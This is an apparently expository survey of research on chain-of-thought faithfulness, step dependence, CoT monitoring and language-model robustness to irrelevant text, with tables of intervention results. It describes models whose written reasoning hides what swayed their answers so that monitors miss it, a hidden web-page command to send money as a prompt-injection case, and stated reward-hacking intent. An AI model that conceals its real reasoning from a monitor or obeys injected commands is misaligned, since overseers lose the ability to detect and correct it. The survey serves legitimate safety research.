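# Step-Dependent Reasoning and Robustness to Irrelevant Text in Language Models

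## Chains of thought, monitors and irrelevant text

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. It often improves the answer, and a person or a second model can check it for mistakes or signs of misconduct. This check is of little use if the model would have given the same answer whatever the chain contained, so some researchers train models to depend on their written steps. Other researchers study a seemingly separate weakness, which is that language models tend to go wrong when a document, web page or maths problem contains irrelevant text. Together, these two lines of research raise the question of whether training a model to depend on its written steps also makes it easier to mislead with irrelevant or hostile text.

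### How a model uses its own writing

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it processes everything in its context: the developer's instructions, the user's question, any documents or search results, and whatever it has written so far. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The model's own words and other people's arrive in much the same form. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a single stream of text in which labels mark roles, such as the user's turn or a tool's output. Any sentence in the context can shift the next token, whether the model or someone else wrote it.

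Written reasoning is useful because later steps can use the results of earlier ones. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user asking for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to reach 30 cm. When it writes the sum, the 13 is already in the context, so the model only has to read it.

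Short problems don't require a model to write out its reasoning, but long ones generally do. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass information up through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A result computed in a late layer can reach an early layer only through the token the model writes. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that any sufficiently long series of steps, each building on the last, must pass through the chain of thought, which they describe as a form of working memory.

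Users first got chains of thought by prompting an ordinary model to think step by step. Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain before it answers. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer. Korbak and colleagues see an opportunity in this, because an ungraded chain may contain things that training would punish in an answer, such as an intention to cheat. But rewarding correct answers does not require the chain to be accurate.

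A monitor is a person or model that reads the chain of thought to detect errors or misconduct. It is mostly a model, since there is too much text for people to read. When it flags something, the surrounding system can block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case for review. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that frontier labs already use such monitors. Misbehaving models sometimes state their intent openly in the chain of thought, and Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" as an example.

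### Faithfulness, step dependence and monitorability

Three properties of a chain of thought are easy to confuse but do not always occur together in practice, and much of the argument depends on which of them an experiment measured.

Faithfulness means that the written reasoning reflects how the model produced its answer. Barez and colleagues illustrate unfaithful reasoning by adding to the triangle prompt a false statement that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32. A model may then write 32 in its last step and answer 32 without mentioning that statement, so the chain looks like a calculation even though the model copied the number. In a larger experiment, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave models hints about the answer and checked whether their reasoning mentioned them. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's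 R1 39% of the time. Both are reasoning models from early 2025, and the questions were not hard enough to require a chain, so results might differ on harder tasks. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that tests of this type can overstate unfaithfulness.

Step dependence is how much the answer changes when a reasoning step changes. In the triangle chain, for example, we can replace 13 with 16 and let the model continue. If it answers 33, the altered step affected the answer. If it answers 30 without comment, it bypassed the step and got the hypotenuse from somewhere else. Barez and colleagues describe chains in which models do the same with their own errors, continuing as if they had written the correct value and never flagging the discrepancy. A model might also write that 16 must be wrong, recompute, and answer 30. This case is harder to classify because the model used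 the altered text even though its answer didn't change.

Step dependence is only one part of faithfulness. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, point out that when an edit to the reasoning changes the answer, the model may be re-reading a transcript that the edit made inconsistent. The change shows that the text influences the answer, but not whether the original text described the computation the model would have used without the edit.

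Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Depending on the monitor's job, the property might be whether code cheats on its tests or whether some detail of the prompt swayed the answer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formalises this by comparing the accuracy of an ideal monitor that has the chain with that of an ideal monitor that has only the prompt. The prompt-only monitor is a sensible baseline because a chain that merely restates the question should not count towards monitorability.

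A chain of thought can be hard to monitor even when the model cannot answer correctly without it. Bürger and colleagues found this in medical diagnosis. They kept cases where the model had almost no chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without a chain, and compared its answers with and without particular facts about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the chains almost never mentioned this influence. The researchers' explanation is that a model may need the chain for one step, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while another fact influences the answer directly. A monitor checking the chain for the influence of sex would then find nothing.

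Barez and colleagues are sceptical of chains of thought as explanations, but they accept that an unfaithful chain can still help a monitor if it contains some information about a malicious intention.

### Two concerns from 2023

Two papers from 2023 set out the concern that a model's written reasoning may not drive its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts in which the correct option in the example questions was always under the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the final question, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasoning to justify it. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the ordering.

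In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. In their example, the chain for the factorial 5! is edited to give 100 instead of 120. If the model then answers 100, it is probably not ignoring the chain. They tried several such alterations on a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), using eight multiple-choice tasks. The chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems.

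So chains sometimes matter a great deal, which is more encouraging than the conclusion usually drawn from Turpin and colleagues. But on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model has less use for written reasoning when it can already solve the problem without it. If they are right, chains will become optional for more tasks as models improve. They acknowledge that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning, so their tests could reveal particular failures but could not show that any chain was faithful.

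The other concern, distractors, grew out of work on arithmetic. A distractor is text in the context that is irrelevant to the task, even if it seems relevant. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 easy grade-school math problems, in many variants. In one problem, Claire will turn 20 in two years, Jessica is six years older than Claire, and the task is to find Jessica's current age, which is 24. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer.

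With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95 of the 100 original problems. Its accuracy on the altered versions was 72.4%, and it got only 6 of the 100 problems right in every version tried. The last figure is a harsh measure because the test used 4,000 altered problems, about forty per original, and one wrong answer failed the whole set. A model that got each version right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would still fail more than half of the sets. The fall from 95% to 72.4% is still serious, and it is a better guide to how often one stray sentence does harm.

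Shi and colleagues also found that telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and that sampling several chains and taking the majority answer raised it to 88.1%. Irrelevant sentences that shared words with the original problem had a different effect from those that did not, while the size of the numbers in them made little difference. Codex predates reasoning models, and its scores don't indicate how a current system would perform.

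A prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text the model reads, such as a document or tool output, so that the model acts on them. For example, a web page might contain a hidden command to send money, and an agent (a model that can take actions such as browsing or making payments) might carry it out while researching something else. Korbak and colleagues give an example of what a monitor could find in such a case: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Distractors can also influence a model when they should not, though nobody need have written them with bad intentions, and they call for a different judgement. A model must recognise that a distractor is irrelevant, but an injected command may be entirely on topic, so the model must recognise instead that the command's author has no authority to give it.

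### Two hypotheses

The case for a conflict is clearest in a training method. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, corrupt a step in the model's reasoning, for instance by changing a minus sign to a plus, and penalise the model if its answer stays the same. In one example, where the corrupted step reads 20 + 8, a model with standard training keeps its original answer of 12, while a model trained with the new method changes its answer to 28. This should help someone designing a monitor, because the answer now follows from the written reasoning, but a user who wanted the right answer no longer gets it if someone has altered that reasoning.

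If a model has learned to follow whatever appears in its reasoning, it may also follow a sentence that enters its reasoning from a web page. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, note that tool outputs, retrieved documents and hostile injections can all enter through the chain of thought. They corrupted steps in the reasoning of small models and found that the models mostly ignored the corruption on easy arithmetic but followed it much more often on hard tasks. Hard tasks are also where monitoring benefits most from reasoning that affects the answer.

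Ignoring the chain of thought offers little protection against irrelevant text, though. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain and one that bypasses it. A distractor in the prompt could take either route. A model that bypasses its own reasoning may be unaffected by a corrupted step and still be misled by the irrelevant sentence about Claire's father. If bad text has to pass through the chain to affect the answer, a monitor at least has a chance of detecting it there.

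The opposite hypothesis is that step dependence helps a model reject irrelevant text, because noticing a problem and acting on it is itself reasoning. Suppose the model writes that the father's age is not needed. That remark protects the answer only if later steps depend on it.

Some evidence supports this. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini spend more computation on reasoning, with no special training against the attacks they studied. The attacks' success rate fell towards zero in many cases, with important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that open-source reasoning models also generally resisted prompt injection better as their reasoning budget grew. Jia and Mu found that, on the hardest of their three benchmarks, a small reasoning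 model followed corrupted steps to a wrong answer 17% of the time, compared with 41% and 66% for two models without reasoning training.

None of this settles the matter, because a model could write more reasoning and resist more attacks while its answer depends less on any single step. The low figure for Jia and Mu's reasoning model could come from catching the errors or from ignoring them, and they found that the split between these explanations changed greatly with the instructions they gave to the model that sorted the cases. The distinction matters for training because a penalty like the one Akter and colleagues use applies to any model whose answer survives the corruption, including one that noticed the wrong sign and corrected it.

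## How a model's dependence on its written steps is measured

A step intervention changes part of a model's chain of thought and compares the resulting answer with the original. Interventions differ in what they change and what the model can do afterwards, so the same model can look heavily dependent on its reasoning in one test and almost independent of it in another. In some tests, a model counts as dependent only if it accepts a mistake in its chain of thought.

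### Four kinds of step intervention

In the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues cut each chain after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model answer from what was left. If the model already gives its eventual answer after one sentence, the later sentences did not change it. Averaged over the cut points, roughly 2% of answers differed from the final one on the easiest science questions, and 44% on the algebra problems.

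These figures had little relation to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil-service exams, writing a chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet truncating it changed more answers than on any other task except algebra. So a chain can change a model's answers without improving them. Truncation also can't isolate the effect of a single step, because it removes every later step too.

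In a paraphrase test, a second model rewords the beginning of the chain without changing its meaning, and the original model writes the rest. If the answer changes, the model may have been using something in the phrasing that a reader would miss, such as information hidden in word choice. Lanham and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same after paraphrasing. The test is also a useful control for the other interventions because it identifies models so fragile that any rewording changes their answers.

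A third method replaces one step and keeps all the later steps. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, call the result static faithfulness. The method's weakness is that the later steps still contain the results of the original one. If we change the hypotenuse in the triangle problem from 13 to 16 but leave the line that adds 5, 12 and 13, the model can read the answer, 30, from that line. A low score may therefore mean only that later text overrode the edit.

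The fourth method replaces a step, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30% of a fictional population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the percentage of the whole population who own at least four, which is 7.2%. The edit changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The edit can affect everything the model writes next, but the model can also correct the error, which it can't do when the experimenter supplies the later steps.

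### The log-probability score

Counting changed answers misses cases in which an edit makes the model less sure of an answer that it still gives. Swaroop and colleagues therefore measure how far the probability of the original answer falls:

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

Here q is the question, r the original chain, r′ the altered chain and a the model's original answer. The logarithms are natural, and the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. A score of 0 means that the edit had no effect. A score of 1 means that the original answer became e (about 2.7) times less likely, as when its probability falls from 90% to 33%. A score of 2 means that it became about 7.4 times less likely, and a negative score means that it became more likely.

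The score does not directly show whether the answer changed. A fall in the answer's probability from 90% to 55% scores about 0.5, but the model would still usually give the same answer.

The score depends heavily on the choice of intervention. Swaroop and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned only to give correct final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model averaged 3.47 under truncation, 0.58 when it could continue after the edit, and 0.43 when the later steps stayed fixed. As ratios, these are about 32, 1.8 and 1.5. Most of the truncation score reflects the loss of all the remaining reasoning, so it is a poor measure of how much the model depends on any one step.

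Swaroop and colleagues expect higher scores when the model continues from the edited step, because the whole chain can then change direction. But on another set of maths problems, Mistral-7B scored 1.04 when it continued and 2.05 when the later steps stayed fixed. One likely reason is that the model can correct the edit when it continues.

Swaroop and colleagues replace a step with an unrelated fact of a similar kind, rewritten in the style of the original. A high score means that this fact disrupted the answer, which a test of robustness to irrelevant text would count as a failure. They report that traces scoring below 0.5 typically ignore the inserted step or correct it, while traces scoring above 8, where the original answer has become about 3,000 times less likely, are typically incoherent. The highest scores therefore partly reflect how badly the edit broke the text. They discard the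 traces at both ends of the scale before training on the rest.

Raw scores are hard to compare between models because some models are more confident overall. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead measure the margin by which a model favours the right answer over the best wrong one, corrupt a step, and report the percentage of the margin that disappears. On GSM8K, two of their three models lost about 96% of it. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, Google's Gemma-2-9B was right 99% of the time, yet corrupting its reasoning increased the margin by 52% on average. The written reasoning seems to have made the model less confident in an answer it could reach without it. Ye and colleagues delete everything after the corrupted step and ask for an answer immediately, so a low score could also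 mean that the earlier steps were enough to reach the answer.

### Bypass, self-correction and error propagation

When an edit inserts an error and the model is allowed to continue, three things can happen. Jia and Mu illustrate them with a problem in which someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The model's chain correctly gives 5 + 3 = 8. The edit changes the 3 to 7, so the step reads 5 + 7 = 12, and the model continues from there.

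- In a bypass, the model writes that she has 8 apples and does not mention the 7.
- In a self-correction, it writes that the problem gives 3, not 7, and recalculates to get 8.
- In error propagation, it writes that she now has 12 apples.

Suppose a researcher makes many such edits to chains that originally led to correct answers. If b, s and e are the shares of bypass, self-correction and error propagation, then

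b + s + e = 1

A step-dependence score that counts changed answers equals e, the error propagation rate. A robustness score that counts answers that stay correct equals b + s, which is 1 − e. When both scores are measured on the same edits, any gain on one is therefore an equal loss on the other. For example, if training raises error propagation from 10% to 40%, measured step dependence rises by 30 points and measured robustness falls by 30.

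The log-probability score behaves similarly. If the original answer was certain and we average over every continuation the model might write, the probability of that answer after the edit is 1 − e, so the score is −log(1 − e). A score of 1 then corresponds to error propagation of 63%. Swaroop and colleagues score one sampled continuation at a time, so this formula only approximates their figures, but more error propagation still tends to mean a higher score.

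This trade-off follows from the definitions, so it is not a finding about how models work. It applies only to edits that make correct reasoning incorrect. If an edit corrects a mistake, a model that follows it does well on both measures. The trade-off also doesn't extend to irrelevant sentences in the prompt, because a model could follow every step it has written and still ignore a detail such as the age of Claire's father.

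Counting self-correction as use would remove the conflict between the two scores, even on the same edit. A model that says the 7 is wrong has used the altered step, although its answer has not changed. The use score would then be s + e, the robustness score would still be b + s, and the two would add up to 1 + s. A model that corrected every inserted error would score 1 on both. This only works if researchers can reliably tell self-correction from bypass.

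In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) inserted wrong numbers into the reasoning of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They then sorted the recoveries by hand, separating those in which the model identified the error from those in which it corrected the error without mentioning it. GPT-4 recovered most often when the right number appeared earlier in the text, less often when the error was in a new calculation, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. The apple edit is of the first and easiest kind, because the right number, 3, appears in the question.

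All three models recovered more often when the inserted number was wrong by 101 than when it was wrong by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more announced recoveries and fewer silent ones, while most of the increase in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 came from silent recoveries. Yee and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. If so, training might reduce bypass without also reducing self-correction.

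### Models follow wrong steps more often on harder questions

The largest set of measurements comes from Jia and Mu (September 2026). They gave Gemma-2-9B questions from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied, difficult reasoning tasks), and kept the 7,691 that the model answered correctly in at least three steps. In each chain, they altered a step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted the steps after it and let the model continue. On GSM8K, they changed a number or swapped an operator, such as plus for minus. On the other two sets, they made verbal edits, such as confidently asserting a wrong option, ruling out the right one or reversing a conclusion.

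This gave 21,238 labelled continuations. Another language model sorted most of the cases that simple rules could not. Jia and Mu then repeated the experiment with two other small models.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy before edits | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
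| | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

Gemma's error propagation rose from 3.9% on GSM8K to 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, while its accuracy on the original questions fell. This suggests that a model follows its written reasoning most closely when it can't easily find the answer without it.

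However, GSM8K differed from the other sets in the type of edit as well as in difficulty. To separate the two, Jia and Mu made numerical edits to multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task, and found error propagation of 64.5%, against 3.9% for numerical edits on GSM8K. They also adapted the verbal edits to GSM8K, where only 6.5% led to a wrong answer. In a statistical model of all the continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%.

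The factor of sixteen between 3.9% and 64.5% overstates the contrast, because the GSM8K figure mixes changed numbers with swapped operators, which almost never led Gemma to a wrong answer. When Jia and Mu compared changed numbers alone, the rates were 8.6% on GSM8K and 64.5% on multistep arithmetic. Multistep arithmetic was also an extreme case. Numerical edits to two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, on logical expressions and counting objects, led to wrong answers only 19% and 16% of the time. Verbal edits to multistep arithmetic, which made a false assertion about the answer, did so 18.6% of the time, so Gemma was much more likely to go wrong when an edit changed a number that its next calculation needed.

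The 98.8% is a share of only the variation that the statistical model explains. That model ranks whole groups of questions by difficulty, so it counts anything else that differs between the groups as difficulty.

Jia and Mu consider the comparison within MMLU their cleanest evidence, since all its questions have the same format and received the same kinds of edit. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma was right 93% of the time, to 53.7% in global facts. In college mathematics, where Gemma was right 36% of the time, the propagation rate was 52.2%. The size of the error made little difference. In multistep arithmetic, adding 1 to a number misled the model about as often as more than doubling it.

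Early edits did more harm than late ones. Error propagation was 33.5% for edits a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three-quarters. This is partly because more steps follow an early error. The rate was 19.7% with one or two steps left and 41.0% with nine or more. Ye and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the greatest effect usually 70–85% of the way through. But in their test the model must answer straight after the corrupted step, so an early error has no later steps to spread through.

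Llama-3.1-8B showed the same rise with difficulty, at higher rates. It followed numerical edits to a wrong answer about 78% of the time on multistep arithmetic and about 12% of the time on GSM8K. One test failed because Llama wrote nothing more in 97.7% of cases after Jia and Mu inserted a confident statement of a wrong answer into its GSM8K reasoning. The model apparently treated the statement as its final answer. Jia and Mu left these cases out of their main results.

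The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was trained on the output of DeepSeek's larger reasoning model R1. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, it followed errors far less often than the other two models. Jia and Mu suggest that it learned to check its work during training. But they edited only the numbered steps that it writes after its long initial reasoning. If that reasoning was still in the context, the model could have copied the right value from there. The sample for this model was also much smaller, at 1,603 continuations, and its accuracy on GSM8K was far below the roughly 85% in its public results.

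Other evidence suggests that this model relies a good deal on its reasoning. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked models for an answer before and after they reasoned about commonsense, analytical and science questions. Three distilled models, including the one that Jia and Mu tested, changed their answer in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models with full reasoning training. The comparison with Jia and Mu's results is loose because the questions differed, but it suggests that a model can depend on its chain of thought as a whole and still reject a wrong step within it.

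Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that a chain's influence on the answer does not always match its faithfulness. They added misleading cues to the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and examined cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. In some distilled models, the chain never mentioned the cue, but the probability of the suggested answer still rose as the chain went on. In the reasoning models, that probability was often high from the start, even when the chain attributed the answer to the cue.

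### Problems with the labels

Jia and Mu tested models with seven to nine billion parameters, and much larger models may not show the same rates. The labels could also be wrong, so Jia and Mu had two people independently label 500 of Gemma's continuations. These two people agreed in every case on whether error propagation had occurred, and their labels matched the original ones on this point 96% of the time.

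In a small random sample checked by people, their labels differed from the software's only on BIG-Bench Hard. People found error propagation in 6 of the 25 BIG-Bench Hard continuations (24%), while the software had found it in 11 (44%). The software had misread some correct answers, for instance by taking a stray letter "A" as the chosen option. The rates in the same sample were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the order of the three sets did not change. The gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is probably smaller than the one reported in the main results, but 25 cases are too few to say by how much.

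The distinction between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. Jia and Mu gave the judge four sets of instructions for the 15,336 continuations without error propagation. It labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of them as bypass, depending on the instructions.

The disagreement is over models that use the right value without comment. In one example, the altered step says that "not true" evaluates to true, and the model computes the expression correctly without mentioning the error. Under the judge's original instructions, this counts as an implicit correction, but both human labellers called it bypass. Their labels were closest to those produced by the instructions that gave 89.2%, which suggests that the self-correction column in the table is too high. Yee and colleagues had the same difficulty two years earlier. They tried to automate the labelling of recoveries but could not make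 it accurate enough, so they did it by hand.

A lenient judge weakens any score that rewards self-correction but not bypass, because a model could appear to use its reasoning simply by getting the right answer.

### Some steps matter and others do not

Text edits also introduce an inconsistency into the model's input. Activation patching avoids this by changing the model's internal state instead of the text. As a transformer processes each token, it computes numbers, called activations, that represent the token in context. A researcher runs the model on two versions of a problem, copies the activations at one step from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match.

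Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane measured this dependence with chains of two to six lookups among invented words. The prompt lists facts linking one word to another, and the model writes down each word it reaches. For each step, they made a second version of the problem in which that step leads to a different word, so they knew which final answer should appear if the model used the step. In Qwen3-4B, patching a step produced that answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for patching a random position. Patching the original fact in the prompt produced it 83% of the time, which sets a practical ceiling.

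Editing the text of the same steps gave 88.2%, so the usual test overstated dependence by about 11 points. The gap was 20 points on problems with two lookups and under 7 points on problems with six. Some of the apparent dependence, especially on easy problems, seems to come from the model's reaction to the edited text.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B does not fit Jia and Mu's pattern. Its patching score fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six, so its steps mattered less as the problems got harder. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane require one specific new answer, whereas Jia and Mu count any wrong answer as error propagation, so a weak model that is merely confused by an edit would score low on the first test and high on the second. Even so, greater difficulty does not guarantee that a model will use its steps.

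In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) patched the whole chain at one layer at a time, replacing its activations with ones from a run without a chain. They compared the damage with that from patching other tokens. In most of their eleven models, the chain's influence was confined to a few layers. In Qwen3-4B it was zero at every layer, although that model's steps mattered 76.9% of the time in the lookups.

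The difference may come from the tasks. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues mainly used yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, which a model can often answer directly, and they found that the chain had more influence on maths problems that needed longer calculations. They also warn that a low score at one layer doesn't prove the model bypassed the chain, since it may already have moved the information from the chain to other tokens.

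Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, studied individual steps in much larger models, up to 1.1 trillion parameters. If two steps both establish that x is 4, altering either one alone may have no effect, so a simple test would classify both as irrelevant. To account for this redundancy, they alter each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small errors in the numbers of all the earlier steps. The first test shows whether the answer needs the step, and the second shows whether the step can support the answer by itself. A step's score is the average size of the two changes in the answer's probability.

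On a set of competition maths problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, one of the largest models tested, changed the probability by half a percentage point or less. For Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%. Steps that mattered were mixed with others that didn't in the same chain, and some passages in which the model appeared to check its work had almost no effect. One large model kept most of its accuracy when the lower-scoring half of its steps was removed, which supports the view that those steps contributed little.

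Many of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. Similarly, *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that the attention heads that focus on particular earlier sentences attend most to sentences used to plan, express uncertainty or check results, and very little to those used to calculate. This attention was weakly correlated (0.22) with a sentence's effect on later text. Still, many step interventions change a number in a calculation, so they may be testing the kind of sentence that matters least.

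### Switching between using and ignoring a step

Whether a model uses a step can be changed by editing the model's activations. Zhao and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations of high-scoring and low-scoring steps and used it as a direction inside the model. They added this direction to the activations of altered steps that the model had been ignoring. In a distilled model with seven billion parameters, this turned right answers into wrong ones in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random direction. Subtracting it from altered steps that had misled the model restored the right answer in 56% of cases, compared with 27% for a random direction.

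The internal change that made the model use a step also made it vulnerable to an error in that step. But when a model had ignored its own correct check and answered wrongly, making this change, by adding the direction, corrected the answer in up to about 51% of cases.

The effect was uneven, however. In a Llama model on another set of problems, adding the direction misled the model in only 14% of cases. All these figures come from whichever layer worked best. Jia and Mu had less success with a similar method in Gemma. No single direction changed its behaviour, and a combination of eight changed 14 of 57 cases of error propagation. This may be because Jia and Mu applied the change while the model was writing its continuation, whereas Zhao and colleagues applied it to the altered step.

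A model can also make this switch without outside help. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, as it added pairs of three-digit numbers one digit at a time. When they changed a number in the chain of thought, the model's next result matched the change only 39.3% of the time on average. Even at the end, where the model only had to copy the total, it gave the altered total about half the time and the original one otherwise.

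When the model could continue freely, people who read 60 of its continuations found that it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In 13.3%, it reasoned with the error but still gave the right answer. In the remaining 10%, it cancelled the error with an extra step without acknowledging it. For example, after an edit had changed 252 + 100 to 252 + 500, the model subtracted 325 and reached the correct total of 427. A monitor would see valid arithmetic, but the model could only have chosen 325 if it already had the answer or could work it out some other way.

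Kang and colleagues then tested whether the edit itself had changed how the model worked. They recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each point, on unedited problems and forced it to use them on edited ones. For one step of the addition, the share of results that matched the edit rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. With patterns from other edited problems, the share was 14.7%, so the rise did not come just from forcing attention patterns on the model. The model appears to rely on this step normally but to draw on other information when it detects something wrong.

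On this evidence, text edits can understate how much a model uses its reasoning when the text is unedited, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that they overstate it. Both can be true, because the outcome probably depends on whether the model has another way to reach the answer. GPT-OSS-20B can add two three-digit numbers without written steps, so it can abandon a suspicious step. A small model following six lookups through invented words is much less able to answer without its steps.

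## Training models so that each step changes the answer

Telling a model to rely on its reasoning has little effect. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from chains of thought and counted how often the answer changed. When DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether reviews were positive or negative, 14.1% of deletions changed its answer. When asked to explain why each step was necessary, the model wrote more steps, but the figure rose only to 15.4%.

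Researchers have therefore tried to train models whose answers depend on each reasoning step. Most of their methods damage the reasoning chain and favour a model whose answer changes as a result. These methods differ in how they treat a model that detects the damage and recovers.

### Penalising an unchanged answer

A model trained with Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR) answered 28 instead of 12 after a minus sign was changed to a plus. The paper on CSR has had several titles, and has been called *Causal Consistency Regularization* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) since January 2026. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), describes the procedure.

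The model reads a question X and writes a chain T and an answer Y. An editing program turns T into a broken version, T′, for instance by swapping an operator. The model then reads the question with T′ in place of T and gives a new set of probabilities for the possible answers. Training reduces this quantity:

L_task − λ · KL(p(Y | T, X) ‖ p(Y | T′, X))

L_task is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability after its original chain. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The formula subtracts it, so training pushes the two sets apart. λ sets how much the KL term counts relative to accuracy, and 0.5 worked best.

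Suppose the only possible answers are 12 and 28, and the model gives 12 a probability of 90% after its original chain. If it still gives 12 a probability of 90% after the broken chain, the KL term is zero. If it instead gives 28 a probability of 90%, the term is about 1.76, which lowers the total loss by 0.88. By comparison, raising the probability of the correct answer to 100% after the original chain would lower L_task by only about 0.1. Training therefore strongly pushes the model away from 12 when the chain is broken.

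On GSM8K, a version of Llama-2-13B with ordinary fine-tuning changed its answer after 22.4% of the edits. Training with a reward for correct individual steps raised this to 52.3%, and CSR raised it to 85.1%. Accuracy on unedited problems was similar, at 81.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 80.5% with CSR. But the sensitivity score covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, so in arithmetic every changed answer is a correct answer lost. The share of correct answers that stayed correct after a step was broken fell from 77.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 14.9% with CSR.

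In the example with 12 and 28, Jessie has 20 dollars and spends 8 on crayons, and the edited line says that she has 20 + 8 = 12 dollars left. The editor changed the sign but not the result. The trained model answers 28, disregarding both the question and the written result, which still give 12.

A model that detects the wrong sign and keeps its answer of 12 receives the same penalty as one that never used the chain. A checking program applies the penalty only when the original chain was valid and the edited one is not. This keeps meaningless edits out of training, but it also makes the penalty apply mostly to correct answers.

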